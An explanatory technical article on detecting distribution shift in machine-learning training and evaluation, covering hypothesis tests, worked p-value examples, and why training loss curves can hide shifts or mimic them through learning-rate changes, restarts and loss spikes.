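# Detecting Distribution Shift in Model Training and Evaluation with Statistical Tests

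## Distribution shift and what a statistical test can say about it

Distribution shift is a change in the probability distribution that produces a machine learning model's data. People train a model on examples gathered at one time and place, then use it on data from another, where the mix of inputs or their meaning may differ. A shift can also happen during training, if the mix of examples changes partway through. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) observed that machine learning systems tend to fail silently when their inputs change, and that the teams running them rarely checked incoming data for such changes.

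Engineers often use the training loss curve, a plot of the model's error during training, to look for distribution shift. The data, the model and chance all affect this curve. A statistical test is a narrower tool that compares two sets of data and measures how surprising their difference would be if the underlying distribution had not changed.

### The training loop

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights, which training changes in small steps. At each step, the training program runs the model on a small group of examples, called a batch, and computes the loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get further from the correct answers. The average loss over the batch is the training loss at that step. The program then calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers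 it. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, trained networks on 40,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 128 images per batch, one pass through the data took about 313 steps.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one step of training. A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, so two runs on the same data with different seeds will produce different loss curves. The held-out loss is the model's average error on the held-out set, a fixed group of examples never used in training. Rabanser and colleagues kept 20,000 CIFAR-10 images out of training and split them in half. They applied an artificial shift to one half and compared samples from it with the untouched half. The untouched half served as the reference sample, which shows what the data look like without a shift.

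### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Write x for an input and y for its label, the answer that the model should give. The old data come from a joint distribution P(x, y), which assigns a probability to every combination of input and label, and the new data come from Q(x, y). Distribution shift means that P(x, y) and Q(x, y) differ. *Shift Happens* (2021) gives the same definition under the name "dataset shift", and other authors write "drift". A joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

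P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y)

P(y|x) is the probability of label y given input x, and P(x|y) is the probability of input x given label y. Kinds of shift are usually named according to which factor changes and which stays fixed.

Under **covariate shift**, the inputs change but P(y|x) does not. *Distribution Shift*, from the documentation of DataEval (a software library for examining datasets), gives the example of a vehicle detector that learned mostly from clear daytime images and then has to work in heavy fog. The correct label for each image does not change, but the images now come from a region of the input space where the model had few examples.

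Under **label shift**, the proportions of the labels change but P(x|y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. After training in August, the model flags about 0.1% of patients for months, then 5% in January. An outbreak has made pneumonia more common, but the disease still looks the same on an X-ray.

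**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between input and label. Lenders face it when the economy or their own loan policy changes suddenly, which *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) calls common. For example, an applicant with the same income and debts may be a good risk one year and a bad one the next.

Label shift usually changes P(y|x) as well, so a definition of it must state what stays the same as well as what changes. In an invented example for the pneumonia clinic, 80% of patients with pneumonia cough, and 10% of the others do. If 0.1% of 100,000 patients have pneumonia, then 80 of the 10,070 who cough have it, or 0.8%. If 5% have it, the count is 4,000 of 13,500, or 30%. P(pneumonia|cough) has risen although P(cough|pneumonia) is still 80%. Definitions of concept shift also differ. Wong (2022), in the lecture notes *Distribution shift*,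 counts any change in P(y|x). The taxonomy in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) is stricter. It requires either that P(x) stays the same while P(y|x) changes, or that P(y) stays the same while P(x|y) changes, and it puts all remaining cases in a class called "other shift".

Real changes often mix the kinds, and the data may not reveal which one has occurred. New inputs frequently arrive without labels. In the clinic, the analyst would then see only that the share of patients who cough had risen from about 10% to 13.5%. Either an outbreak of pneumonia or a harmless cold going round would produce that rise. Lipton and colleagues state more generally that, without assumptions about how the joint distribution changes, nobody can detect, measure and correct a shift from labelled old data and unlabelled new data. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023)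 likewise concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift. Concept shift can leave P(x) unchanged, in which case no comparison of inputs will find it, however many inputs the analyst collects. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest kind for any learning system, since no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in what the labels mean.

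### Outliers, overfitting and changes in the model

A single strange example is not a shift, because any broad distribution occasionally produces rare items. If one web page in a thousand has always been in Latin, another Latin page is to be expected, but a rise to one in a hundred is a shift even though every individual page looks familiar. Rabanser and colleagues test for a change in the data as a whole, and they say that their framework cannot decide whether any given example is out of place. According to DataEval, a batch may also pass a drift test while containing a handful of real anomalies, too few to change the overall result.

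Overfitting can look like a distribution shift too. A model overfits when it learns patterns specific to its training examples along with the general ones. Its training loss keeps falling while its held-out loss levels off or rises. This growing gap appears even when the training and held-out sets come from a random split of one collection, so the gap alone doesn't show that their distributions differ.

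Finally, the model itself may have changed. In the pneumonia example, the model stayed fixed between August and January, so the jump from 0.1% to 5% must have come from a change in the distribution of X-rays. During training, however, the weights change at every step, so a change in loss between batches may reflect different data, a different model or both.

### The logic of a hypothesis test

A statistical test for distribution shift tests the claim, called the null hypothesis, that the reference sample and the new sample come from the same distribution. Even if this claim is true, the samples will differ a little because each is drawn at random. The analyst therefore needs to know whether the observed difference is larger than random sampling would usually produce.

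The test statistic summarizes the difference between the samples as a single number, which typically grows as they differ more. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if nothing has changed. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the calculation rests on many assumptions besides this null hypothesis, including that the sampling was random and that nobody chose the analysis because of its result. A small p-value means that the data fit badly with the whole set of assumptions, but it does not identify which one is false.

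For a yes-or-no decision, the analyst chooses a threshold in advance, often 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is at or below it. Two error properties describe such a rule:

- The false alarm rate is how often the test reports a change when there is none. With a threshold of 0.05 and sound assumptions, it is about 5%.
- Power is how often the test reports a change of a given size when there is one. It rises with the size of the change and with the number of examples.

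The analyst sets the false alarm rate directly by choosing the threshold, but has no such direct control over power. Navarro and Foxcroft point out in their statistics textbook that tests are designed to keep false alarms rare but offer no corresponding guarantee about missed changes. With few examples, a test can miss a large shift most of the time and still have the false alarm rate the analyst chose.

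This is why failure to reject does not show that nothing changed. The data may be as compatible with a serious change as with none. People often misread non-significant results this way. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals read statistical results. In one line of work on Australian students, 39% took a non-significant test to mean "no effect", but only 13% did so when the researchers presented the results as confidence intervals, which give a range of plausible sizes for the effect.

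A rejection can also be misread. The main mistake is to treat the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It cannot be that probability, because its calculation assumes the null hypothesis. Even experienced people make such mistakes. In one study that Lytsy and colleagues cite, 80% of methodology instructors endorsed at least one of six false statements about a significant result.

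### A worked example: the share of code

Suppose a team trains a language model on documents from the web. Its reference sample of 1,000 documents includes 200 that are computer code, and a new random sample of the same size includes 240. The null hypothesis is that the share of code is the same in the two streams of documents from which the samples were drawn.

The observed shares are 0.20 and 0.24, a difference of 0.04. If the null hypothesis is true, there is only one underlying share, and both samples carry information about it. For this reason, as Penn State's *Normal Approximation Method Formulas* explains, the calculation pools them:

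pooled share = (200 + 240) / (1,000 + 1,000) = 0.22

The standard error measures how much the difference between two such samples would typically vary by chance alone:

standard error = √(0.22 × 0.78 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0185

The test statistic, which Virginia Tech's *Inference for Two-Sample Proportions* sets out in general form, is the observed difference in units of the standard error:

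z = 0.04 / 0.0185 ≈ 2.16

With samples this large, z follows the standard bell curve closely when nothing has changed. About 1.5% of that curve lies above 2.16 and another 1.5% below −2.16. The team would have cared about a change in either direction, so the p-value includes both tails and is about 0.03.

The team rejects the null hypothesis at a threshold of 0.05 but would not at 0.01. If the share of code had stayed the same, a gap of 40 documents or more would appear in about three out of a hundred comparisons. This is some evidence of a change, but not much. Wasserstein and Lazar, in the American Statistical Association's guidance, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, call a p-value near 0.05 weak evidence when it stands alone.

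The probability that the share has changed is not 97% either, because it depends on how common changes are, which the test does not take into account. Suppose the team makes 100 such comparisons, and the share has gone from 20% to 24% in 10 of them. The test has about 58% power against that change, so it detects about six of the ten. Among the 90 unchanged cases, a 5% false alarm rate yields four or five false alarms. Over 40% of the alarms would then be false, even though the test is working as designed.

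A non-significant result would have been weak evidence that the share had not risen. If it had really risen by four points, a test on 1,000 documents per sample would have missed the increase 42% of the time. The team would need about 1,700 documents per sample to raise the power to 80%.

The p-value also says little about the size of the change, because it mixes the size of the difference with the number of documents:

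| Documents in each sample | Share of code, old and new | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20% and 24% | 0.68 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 20% and 24% | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| 100,000 | 20% and 20.4% | 2.23 | 0.03 |

A gap of less than half a point is significant among 100,000 documents, even though a gap of four points is unremarkable among 100. A confidence interval is more informative. For the original samples, the 95% interval for the change runs from about 0.4 to 7.6 percentage points, so the share of code may have hardly moved or may have risen by more than a third.

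The test also doesn't identify the cause. A crawler may have reached a new site, or someone may have altered a filter. Or the share may not have changed, and the sampling may have violated the assumption that documents are independent. Suppose the documents arrived in bundles of four from the same source, each bundle either all code or all something else. A sample of 1,000 would then carry only as much information as 250 independent documents. The true standard error would be twice as large, z would fall to 1.08 and the p-value would rise to about 0.28. The calculation also assumes that the team planned a single comparison of code shares. If the team looked through dozens of document types and picked the most striking, or if it repeats the test every morning, the chance of getting a p-value of 0.03 or lower at least once without any shift is greater than 3%.

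The test also misses any change that leaves the share of code the same. If that share stayed at 20% while the code switched from one programming language to another, z would be close to zero. Rabanser and colleagues note the general problem that any summary that maps many different inputs to the same value can stay the same while the inputs change. Finding out whether four extra percentage points of code would hurt the model requires separate evidence about the model's performance.

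The team's next step should depend on the consequences of being wrong. The American Statistical Association's *ASA President’s Task Force Statement on Statistical Significance and Replicability* defends thresholds where someone has to act, provided that they reflect those consequences. A p-value of 0.03 is ample reason to look at the new documents and check the crawler's logs, which takes an afternoon, but it would be a weak reason to discard a week of data.

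## What a training loss curve averages away

The test on the share of code compared the documents themselves. A training loss curve reflects the documents only indirectly, because each point is an average of how badly the model, at that step in training, predicted a whole batch. A change in the data can be large for the examples it affects without noticeably moving that average.

### The loss curve as a statistic

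Let θ_t be the model's weights at step t, and P_t the distribution that supplies the data at that step. For a batch of n examples from P_t, the training loss is the mean of their individual losses ℓ:

L_t = (1/n) × [ℓ(θ_t; x₁, y₁) + … + ℓ(θ_t; x_n, y_n)]

In a language model, y is usually the next token (a word or piece of a word) and x is the text before it. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. The loss is about 0.69 nats if that probability was 50%, and about 3 nats if it was 5%.

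Now write R(θ, P) for the mean loss that weights θ would have over an unlimited supply of examples from P. Each plotted point is a noisy estimate of R(θ_t, P_t). The change between an earlier step s and a later step t has two parts:

R(θ_t, P_t) − R(θ_s, P_s) = [R(θ_t, P_t) − R(θ_s, P_t)] + [R(θ_s, P_t) − R(θ_s, P_s)]

The first bracket compares old and new weights on the same data, so it measures learning. The second compares old and new data under the same weights, so it measures the effect of the shift. The curve shows only their sum. A fall of 0.1 nats may mean that the model improved by 0.1 nats on steady data, or that it improved by 0.3 nats while the data became 0.2 nats harder.

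If a run passes through its data only once, each batch is new to the model when the program computes its loss. The training loss then amounts to a common error measure in work on data streams, where a program tests the model on each example before training on it. Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022), in *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, asked when a rise in this error means that retraining on newer data would help. They proved that a rise in error and a benefit from retraining go together if the best achievable loss stays constant and the learning method gets close to it given enough data. When the best achievable loss changes, the error can rise even though retraining would not help, or fail to rise even though it would.

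A hypothetical classifier has learned the best possible rule from data in which 10% of the labels are random mistakes. If the labellers start to mislabel 20% of the data at random, the classifier's error rate doubles, although no better rule exists. If they instead stop making mistakes but adopt a new rule for 10% of the inputs, the error rate stays at 10%, although a retrained model could now reduce it to zero.

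Even when a change in the data raises the error, the size of the increase does not identify the kind of shift. Hinder and colleagues tested eight types of classifier on eleven datasets, and both covariate shift and concept shift lowered accuracy in almost every combination.

### Four ways a shift stays hidden

A shift in the data can leave the mean loss unchanged. The data's effect on the mean is the sum, over all possible examples, of each example's loss times the change in its probability. This sum is zero when the extra hard examples balance the extra easy ones. For instance, a stream of news articles with a loss of 3 nats each might be replaced by equal parts legal boilerplate at 2 nats and poetry at 4, and the mean would still be 3. A histogram of the individual losses would show the change, but a loss curve shows only their mean.

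Dilution is probably the more common problem. If a share ε of the examples comes from a new source, and the model's loss on them is δ higher than on the rest, the mean loss rises by only ε × δ. Even examples very unlike the old ones can therefore have little effect on the mean if they make up a small share of the batch.

Changes in two sources can also partly cancel. Suppose half the data come from forums and half from encyclopedias. A broken filter lets garbled text into the forum data and raises the loss on it by 0.10 nats, while duplicated pages lower the loss on the encyclopedia data by 0.08 nats. The mean loss rises by only 0.01 nats. Partial cancellation is enough to reduce a visible change to the level of the noise.

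Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023), in *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, observed this kind of cancellation in ordinary training runs. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, using the whole training set at every step, and recorded the loss of each image. The losses of some groups of images moved in opposite directions. When the model relied more on blue sky as a sign of an aeroplane, its loss fell on planes against the sky and rose on other objects against the sky, and the next step reversed both changes. These swings grew for many steps before the overall loss spiked, but the early ones were not apparent in the overall curve because the groups were a small part of the data. The data were the same at every step, so this was not a distribution shift, but a shift with opposite effects on two groups would be just as hard to see in the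 mean.

Finally, the model may learn a new source as quickly as the source's share of the data grows. Suppose the source starts at 1% of each batch, with a mean loss 2 nats above that of the other data. Some thousands of steps later its share is 4% and the gap is 0.5 nats, and later still they are 10% and 0.2 nats. The source adds 0.02 nats to the overall mean at each point, so the tenfold growth in its share has no further effect on the curve.

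A shift can even look like an improvement in learning. In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a reference run to estimate when a language model learns each token. They then continued training from step 2,000 on a new mixture, with more of the texts whose tokens the model tends to learn between steps 2,000 and 3,800 and fewer of the others. The training loss fell faster than on the original mixture, even though the new mixture's lowest attainable loss was higher. Someone who saw only the faster fall could easily have credited it to a better training setup.

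### How dilution hides a change of one percent

Suppose a team is training a language model on Spanish text, and 1% of the sequences (fixed-length stretches of text) start coming from a Portuguese website. If the model's loss is 0.5 nats higher on the Portuguese sequences than on the Spanish ones, the mean loss rises by 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 nats.

If the losses of individual sequences have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, averaging over a batch of 1,024 reduces this noise by a factor of √1,024 = 32, to about 0.016 nats per step. This is still three times the size of the shift, so the change would not be visible from one step to the next.

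Averaging over many steps reduces the noise further. If the team compares the mean loss over k steps before the change with the mean over k steps after it, the standard error of the difference is 0.0156 × √(2/k). For the expected difference to reach three standard errors, or z = 3, the team needs

k = 2 × (3 × 0.0156 / 0.005)² ≈ 176 steps

in each window, or about 360,000 sequences altogether. Even this gives the team only an even chance of success, because the observed z will fall below its expected value about half the time. To have 80% power at a threshold of z = 3, each window would need about 288 steps.

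The required number of steps grows with the inverse square of the rise in the mean, so smaller shifts quickly become impractical to find this way:

| Share of new sequences | Extra loss on each | Rise in the mean | Steps per window for z = 3 | New sequences per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 nats | 0.05 | 2 | 102 |
| 1% | 0.5 nats | 0.005 | 176 | 10 |
| 1% | 0.1 nats | 0.001 | 4,400 | 10 |
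| 0.1% | 0.5 nats | 0.0005 | 17,600 | 1 |

The calculation also assumes that the model does not change, but training keeps changing it. The centres of two adjacent 176-step windows are 176 steps apart. If learning lowers the loss by 0.028 nats per thousand steps, the loss falls by 0.005 nats over that distance, which cancels the rise completely. The team could fit a trend and subtract it, but an error of a few thousandths of a nat in the fitted trend would be as large as the effect.

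Comparing against an older run would not be precise enough either. *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured the gaps between smoothed loss curves of small language models that differed only in initial weights or only in data order. The average gap was substantially more than 0.002 nats, so a difference of 0.005 between two runs could easily come from the seed.

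The same shift is easy to detect in the inputs. Each batch now contains about ten Portuguese sequences. Suppose a language identifier flags all of them and also flags one ordinary sequence in a thousand by mistake. It would flag about one sequence in a normal batch and about eleven in a batch after the change. An alarm that goes off at six or more flagged sequences would sound falsely in roughly one normal batch in 1,500 and catch the change in about 97% of the affected batches. This test usually needs only one step to detect the shift, while the loss comparison needed hundreds.

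Testing the inputs works so much better than testing the loss because Portuguese text was very rare before. The language flag is almost constant in normal data, so a change of one percentage point stands out, while the loss varies widely between normal sequences. This advantage depends on the team having thought to check the language. The language identifier would miss ten Spanish sequences with subtly wrong facts, and the loss might barely change either.

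Speck and Shepard (2026), in *Learned, Then Lost*, measured dilution in real training runs. They trained 32 small language models of 124 million parameters, with eight seeds and four versions of the data for each seed. One version was unaltered. In each of the others, they replaced one of the 256 rows in the batch at step 200 with a row containing a 194-token passage. All four runs with the same seed had identical weights up to that step, so any difference in their loss on that batch came from the replaced row.

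A passage of random keyboard characters raised the batch loss by an average of about 0.001 nats compared with the unaltered run. Since the batch had 256 rows, that is a difference of roughly 0.28 nats in the row containing the passage. Two passages of fluent prose raised the batch loss by 0.0002 and 0.00006 nats, which Speck and Shepard could not distinguish from zero. These comparisons were exploratory and used only eight seeds. An ordinary run has no otherwise identical run to compare it with, and differences of this size would be lost in the noise between batches.

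Each fluent passage was a single row that left no detectable trace in the batch loss when it arrived, but it still changed the models measurably for a time. Fifty steps later, Speck and Shepard compared models that had seen one passage with models that had seen the other. Each group was better at predicting the passage it had seen, by 0.039 nats for one passage and 0.044 for the other, and the sign was the same for all eight seeds. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect either difference.

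### What appears when the average is split

The loss on individual tokens is much less smooth than the average loss. In *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2024) trained a small language model five times, each time with different initial weights and data order. They saved 222 checkpoints per run and measured the loss at each one on a million tokens that the models had not trained on. The overall loss fell smoothly, but the loss on individual tokens often jumped up or down. Among 269 tokens that the models predicted very well in the end but whose loss had risen a lot earlier in training, 92% showed a sudden rise of more than 2.5 bits (about 1.7 nats) that later reversed.

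Many of these jumps recurred across runs. A token's loss curve in one run was typically closer to its curve in another run than 99.93% of other tokens' curves were. The data came in random order from an unchanging distribution, so neither a shift nor an unlucky batch could explain jumps that recurred at similar times. Chang and colleagues attribute them to what the models had learned by that point. A smooth mean can therefore hide jumps in individual tokens' losses, but such jumps are not evidence of a shift.

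Wang and colleagues offer an explanation of how so many jumps add up to a smooth curve. In more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, they found that the loss on a typical token stays on a high plateau, drops over a short interval and then settles on a lower plateau. They describe each drop with an S-shaped function:

loss on token i at step t ≈ final loss + Δ_i × [1 − σ(λ_i(t − τ_i))]

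Here σ rises from 0 to 1, τ_i is the step at the centre of the drop, Δ_i is its size and λ_i is its steepness. Many tokens have an early τ_i and progressively fewer have a late one. Averaging these staggered drops produces the familiar long, gently flattening curve. Its slope therefore depends mostly on how many tokens the model is learning at that moment, and is a poor guide to which ones.

Even the loss on a single example can be an average of several processes. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for sudden gains in skill that leave no visible drop in the loss curve. Its method, POLCA, splits each change in an example's loss according to the directions in which the weights moved. For each direction, it multiplies the slope of the loss by the distance moved and adds a correction for curvature. Summing the results over training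 gives a separate curve for each example and direction.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tried this on a small model that was learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the output digits by their ordinary loss curves, the groups largely matched the digits' positions in the answer. No group captured carrying, since at most 51% of the digits in any group required a carry. With POLCA, 97% of the digits in the best group did. The method has been tested only on models of up to 40 million parameters and requires a lot of computation, so it is hardly a monitoring tool yet. Still, the result suggests that splitting the loss by example will not uncover every change.

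Accuracy, like loss, can improve on some examples while it worsens on others. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tested whether language models choose the right form of a verb, such as "is" or "are". Average accuracy started to rise between steps 256 and 512, gradually in the smaller models. Over roughly the same period, accuracy rose sharply on plural subjects but fell sharply on sentences such as "the athlete near the bikes is", where a plural noun stands between a singular subject and its verb. The models had apparently begun to match the verb to the nearest noun.

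The held-out loss is also an average, and a few examples can dominate it. Venter, Theunissen and Davel (2021), in *Pre-interpolation Loss Behaviour in Neural Networks*, trained small networks to classify images of digits and clothing. In many runs, the mean held-out loss rose while accuracy held steady or improved. They examined four such networks image by image and found that the loss was falling for the great majority of held-out images and rising steeply for a small minority. The images with extreme losses at the end had mostly been outliers for much of the training. A few images can raise the mean this way because the loss on each image has no upper limit. If the loss falls by 0.1 nats on each of 99 images and rises by 15 nats on one, the mean rises by about 0.05 nats. The held-out images never changed, so the rising mean was not evidence of a shift, and it misrepresented what had happened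 to most of them.

The easiest way to split the loss is often by data source. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) shows loss curves from the training of IDEFICS, an 80-billion-parameter model of images and text. The run mixed two types of dataset, labelled cm4 and pmd, and the team plotted the loss on each as well as the average. Some spikes appeared in both curves together, and others in only one. The average alone would not have shown the difference. A spike in only one source narrows the search for a cause, but it doesn't prove that the data in that source changed, since a change in the weights may also affect one kind of data more than another.

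Plotting a separate loss curve for each source greatly reduces dilution. Suppose a known source supplies 1% of the sequences in the earlier example, and the loss on that source rises by 0.5 nats. Its curve averages only ten sequences per step, so it is ten times noisier than the overall curve, but the rise is a hundred times larger. Comparing two windows of about two steps each would give an expected difference of z = 3, while the overall mean would need windows of 176 steps each. This works only if the affected examples share a label. Garbled pages scattered thinly across every source would remain diluted in every curve.

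Per-source curves also miss a change in the mixture of sources. Such a change moves the overall loss when the sources have different losses, as in the IDEFICS run, where the loss was lower on pmd than on cm4. For example, if two sources have losses of 1 and 2 nats, and the share of the harder one rises from 50% to 60%, the overall mean rises by 0.1 nats while both per-source curves stay flat. A team that splits the loss by source therefore also needs to record each source's share of the batch.

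## How ordinary training produces curves that look like a shift

The training loss can jump, bulge or drift while the distribution of the data stays the same. In the equation that split a change in loss into learning and shift, the shift term is then zero, so any change comes from the weights or from chance. The usual causes are the random choice of batches, a new learning rate, a second pass over the data, a faulty restart and instability in the optimizer.

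### Batch sampling and data order

Each batch is a random sample, so some batches are harder than others. In the Spanish example, sampling alone gave the batch loss a standard deviation of about 0.016 nats. If batch losses follow a bell curve, about 13 in every 10,000 will lie more than three standard deviations above the trend. Such a bump normally lasts one step, because the next batch is a fresh draw, so sampling doesn't explain a rise that lasts for dozens of steps.

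The order of the data can produce a loss curve that looks like a distribution shift. In *Loss increases only near end of epoch*, a thread on the forum of the fast.ai software library, a user described a training loss that rose towards the end of a pass over the data. The user had not shuffled the rows, and the last few batches were unrepresentative of the rest. The distribution of the batches did change during the pass, but the dataset stayed the same. Such a rise recurs at the same point in every pass and disappears once the user shuffles the rows.

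### How smoothing turns noise into waves

Raw loss curves are so noisy that people usually smooth them before looking at them. A common method is the exponential moving average, which mixes each new loss L_t into the previous smoothed value:

S_t = 0.99 × S_{t−1} + 0.01 × L_t

*Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining* smoothed its curves with a setting of 0.99. If the raw losses are pure noise around a constant level, this smoothing makes their standard deviation about 14 times smaller and gives points k steps apart a correlation of 0.99^k. The correlation is 0.99 between neighbouring points and still about 0.5 between points 69 steps apart.

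The smoothed curve therefore moves in slow waves. Raw noise crosses its average about every second step, but the smoothed curve crosses it only once every 22 steps on average, and sometimes stays on one side for far longer. From a randomly chosen step, the curve has over a 40% chance of staying on the same side of the average for the next 50 steps. Someone who mistook those 50 points for independent observations would put the chance at less than one in a thousand trillion and conclude that something had changed.

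Eugen Slutsky described this effect in *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes* (1937). He computed moving sums of random numbers and obtained waves that resembled business cycles.

Smoothing also changes the shape of real events. A spike of 10 nats that lasts a single step raises the smoothed curve by 0.1 nats, and half of that remains 69 steps later, so the spike looks like a sudden jump with a slow recovery. A lasting jump in the loss looks like a gradual drift, because the smoothed curve takes 69 steps to show half of it and 229 steps to show 90%. Statistical comparisons are safer with raw losses averaged over windows that do not overlap.

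### Changes in the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each step. Training programs usually raise it from near zero at the start of a run, which is called warm-up, and many lower it towards the end. When a team continues training a finished model, the team often raises the rate again.

*Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) measured what this second warm-up does by itself. Its experiments started from a model trained on the Pile, a public collection of text, and continued training either on the Pile or on a different collection, SlimPajama. The table gives the largest rise in the held-out loss on the Pile:

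| Highest learning rate | Training continues on the Pile | Training continues on SlimPajama |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 0.0006 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The loss rose by 0.1 or 0.2 nats even when the data did not change. The switch to SlimPajama added 0.25 nats at either learning rate, so the higher rate accounts for the rest of the difference. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) reported a similar rise in an earlier test that continued training on the Pile for 50 billion tokens, and concluded that the change of dataset was not the only cause.

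The length of the warm-up affects how abruptly the loss rises. *Scaling Law with Learning Rate Annealing* (2024) fitted an equation that predicts the loss from the learning-rate schedule. According to this equation, a longer warm-up makes the loss rise more smoothly but has little effect on where it ends. So a short warm-up can look like a sudden shift in the data, and a long one like a gradual drift.

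Lowering the learning rate has the opposite effect. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) shows a run in which the loss began to fall much faster as soon as the rate started to drop after a long constant period. A common picture compares the loss to height in a river valley. A high rate carries the model along the river but keeps it bouncing between the slopes, and a lower rate lets it settle towards the bottom. Someone who sees only the loss could think the data had become easier.

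Plotting the learning rate under the loss curve is usually enough to suggest that the schedule caused a bend, since the bend begins at the step where the schedule changes. If the team changed the data at the same step, however, the plot cannot show which change was responsible. This happened in the training of the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on six openly released language models. Partway through, the team switched to a new data mixture with more web text, discarded the optimizer's stored averages and warmed the learning rate up again over 1,000 steps. The loss averaged 0.88 over the last 2,000 steps before the switch and 1.10 over the first 100 steps after it.

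The new mixture probably caused most of that rise. The learning rate averaged about a twentieth of its peak during those first 100 steps, so the weights could not change much. The loss was also still at 0.98 at the end of the phase, 240,000 steps later, which a temporary disturbance from the warm-up would hardly explain. The team would have needed a second run with the same reset on the old mixture to measure the two effects separately.

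### Second passes and faulty restarts

A model usually does better on examples it has already trained on, so the training loss can drop in a single step when a second pass over the dataset begins. *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon* (2024) studies a version of this pattern in which the loss drops at the start of each pass and then climbs until the next one, and it cites several forum threads from users puzzled by it.

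Part of the climb may come from shuffling. If the program reshuffles the data before each pass, an example at the start of a pass last appeared half a pass earlier on average, while an example at the end last appeared one and a half passes earlier on average, so the model has had more time to forget it.

This cause is easy to identify because the drops come at predictable steps. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, with 40,000 images and batches of 128, they would come about every 313 steps. The held-out loss should not drop at the same points, since the model has never trained on those examples.

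A faulty restart can produce a similar drop at a less predictable time. Long runs often stop because of hardware failures, and the team resumes from a checkpoint. The training program has to restore the weights, the optimizer's averages, the learning rate and the position in the data. Suppose a run resumes at step 40,000 with everything restored except the position, so the data loader starts again from the first example. The model repeats its first 40,000 batches, and the loss falls a little. At step 80,000 the loader reaches new text, and the loss goes back up. The rise looks like a shift to harder data, and the logs contain nothing unusual at that step because the mistake happened 40,000 steps earlier.

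A missing learning rate or averages would instead cause a bump in the loss immediately after the restart. In *Loss goes up after loading checkpoint*, a PyTorch forum thread, a user suspected bad sampling and another participant asked about the learning rate and warm-up, but they could not determine which was right from the loss alone.

A record of which examples went into each batch would reveal any unexpected repeats. A team can also test its restart procedure in advance by running 50 steps past a checkpoint, resuming from that checkpoint, and comparing the batches and losses from the two runs. On some systems they should match exactly. In *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i*, Thomas trained a small language model twice with the same seed, on different machines and more than a month apart, and the two final models had identical weights. Larger systems may introduce small random differences,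 so for them the record of examples is the more reliable check.

### Loss spikes

A loss spike is a sharp jump in the training loss, usually followed by a return to the previous trend. *K2-Horizon* counts spikes with a score that compares each loss with a running median, m:

z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD is the median distance of recent losses from their own running medians. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation when the noise is bell-shaped. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. Medians work well for detecting spikes because one extreme loss barely moves them.

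In the first phase of the largest model's training, half of the loss spikes lasted four steps or fewer. In one, the loss rose from 0.89 to 1.07 for a single step and training continued unaffected. In another, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint and retrained through the same stretch, this time without a spike. Such rollbacks make the final curve look smoother than the training was, since 69% of the spikes in that phase occurred on stretches the team later discarded.

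Four of the smaller models trained in pairs, with both models in a pair seeing identical batches at every step. In one pair, the 7-billion-parameter model had 403 spikes on its final path and the 32-billion-parameter model had 100. In the other pair, the counts were 225 and 30. The score depends on each model's own noise level, but differences this large are hard to attribute to data that both models shared.

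The loss can spike even when every training step uses the same data. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes a model with two weights whose product has to match one fixed number, which is the only training data. If training starts where the loss surface is steep and the learning rate is high, each update overshoots the lowest point and lands further up the opposite slope. In one example, the loss rises tenfold within two steps, and then the weights settle in a flatter region.

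Spikes in large models often involve the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into updates. (A gradient gives the slope of the loss with respect to each weight.) Most large language models use Adam or a close relative, which updates each weight by

learning rate × m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the weight's recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant, often 10⁻⁸. Dividing by √v keeps the updates at a similar size whether the gradients are large or small, as long as v is up to date. *COPUS* (2026) traces one group of spikes to an outdated v. Its training system sometimes enlarged the batch and raised the learning rate at the same time, while v still reflected the gradients of the smaller batches. The updates were too large for a few steps, until v reflected the larger batches. These spikes subsided without intervention, and they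 can be identified from the record of batch sizes.

### PaLM and the explanation from Adam

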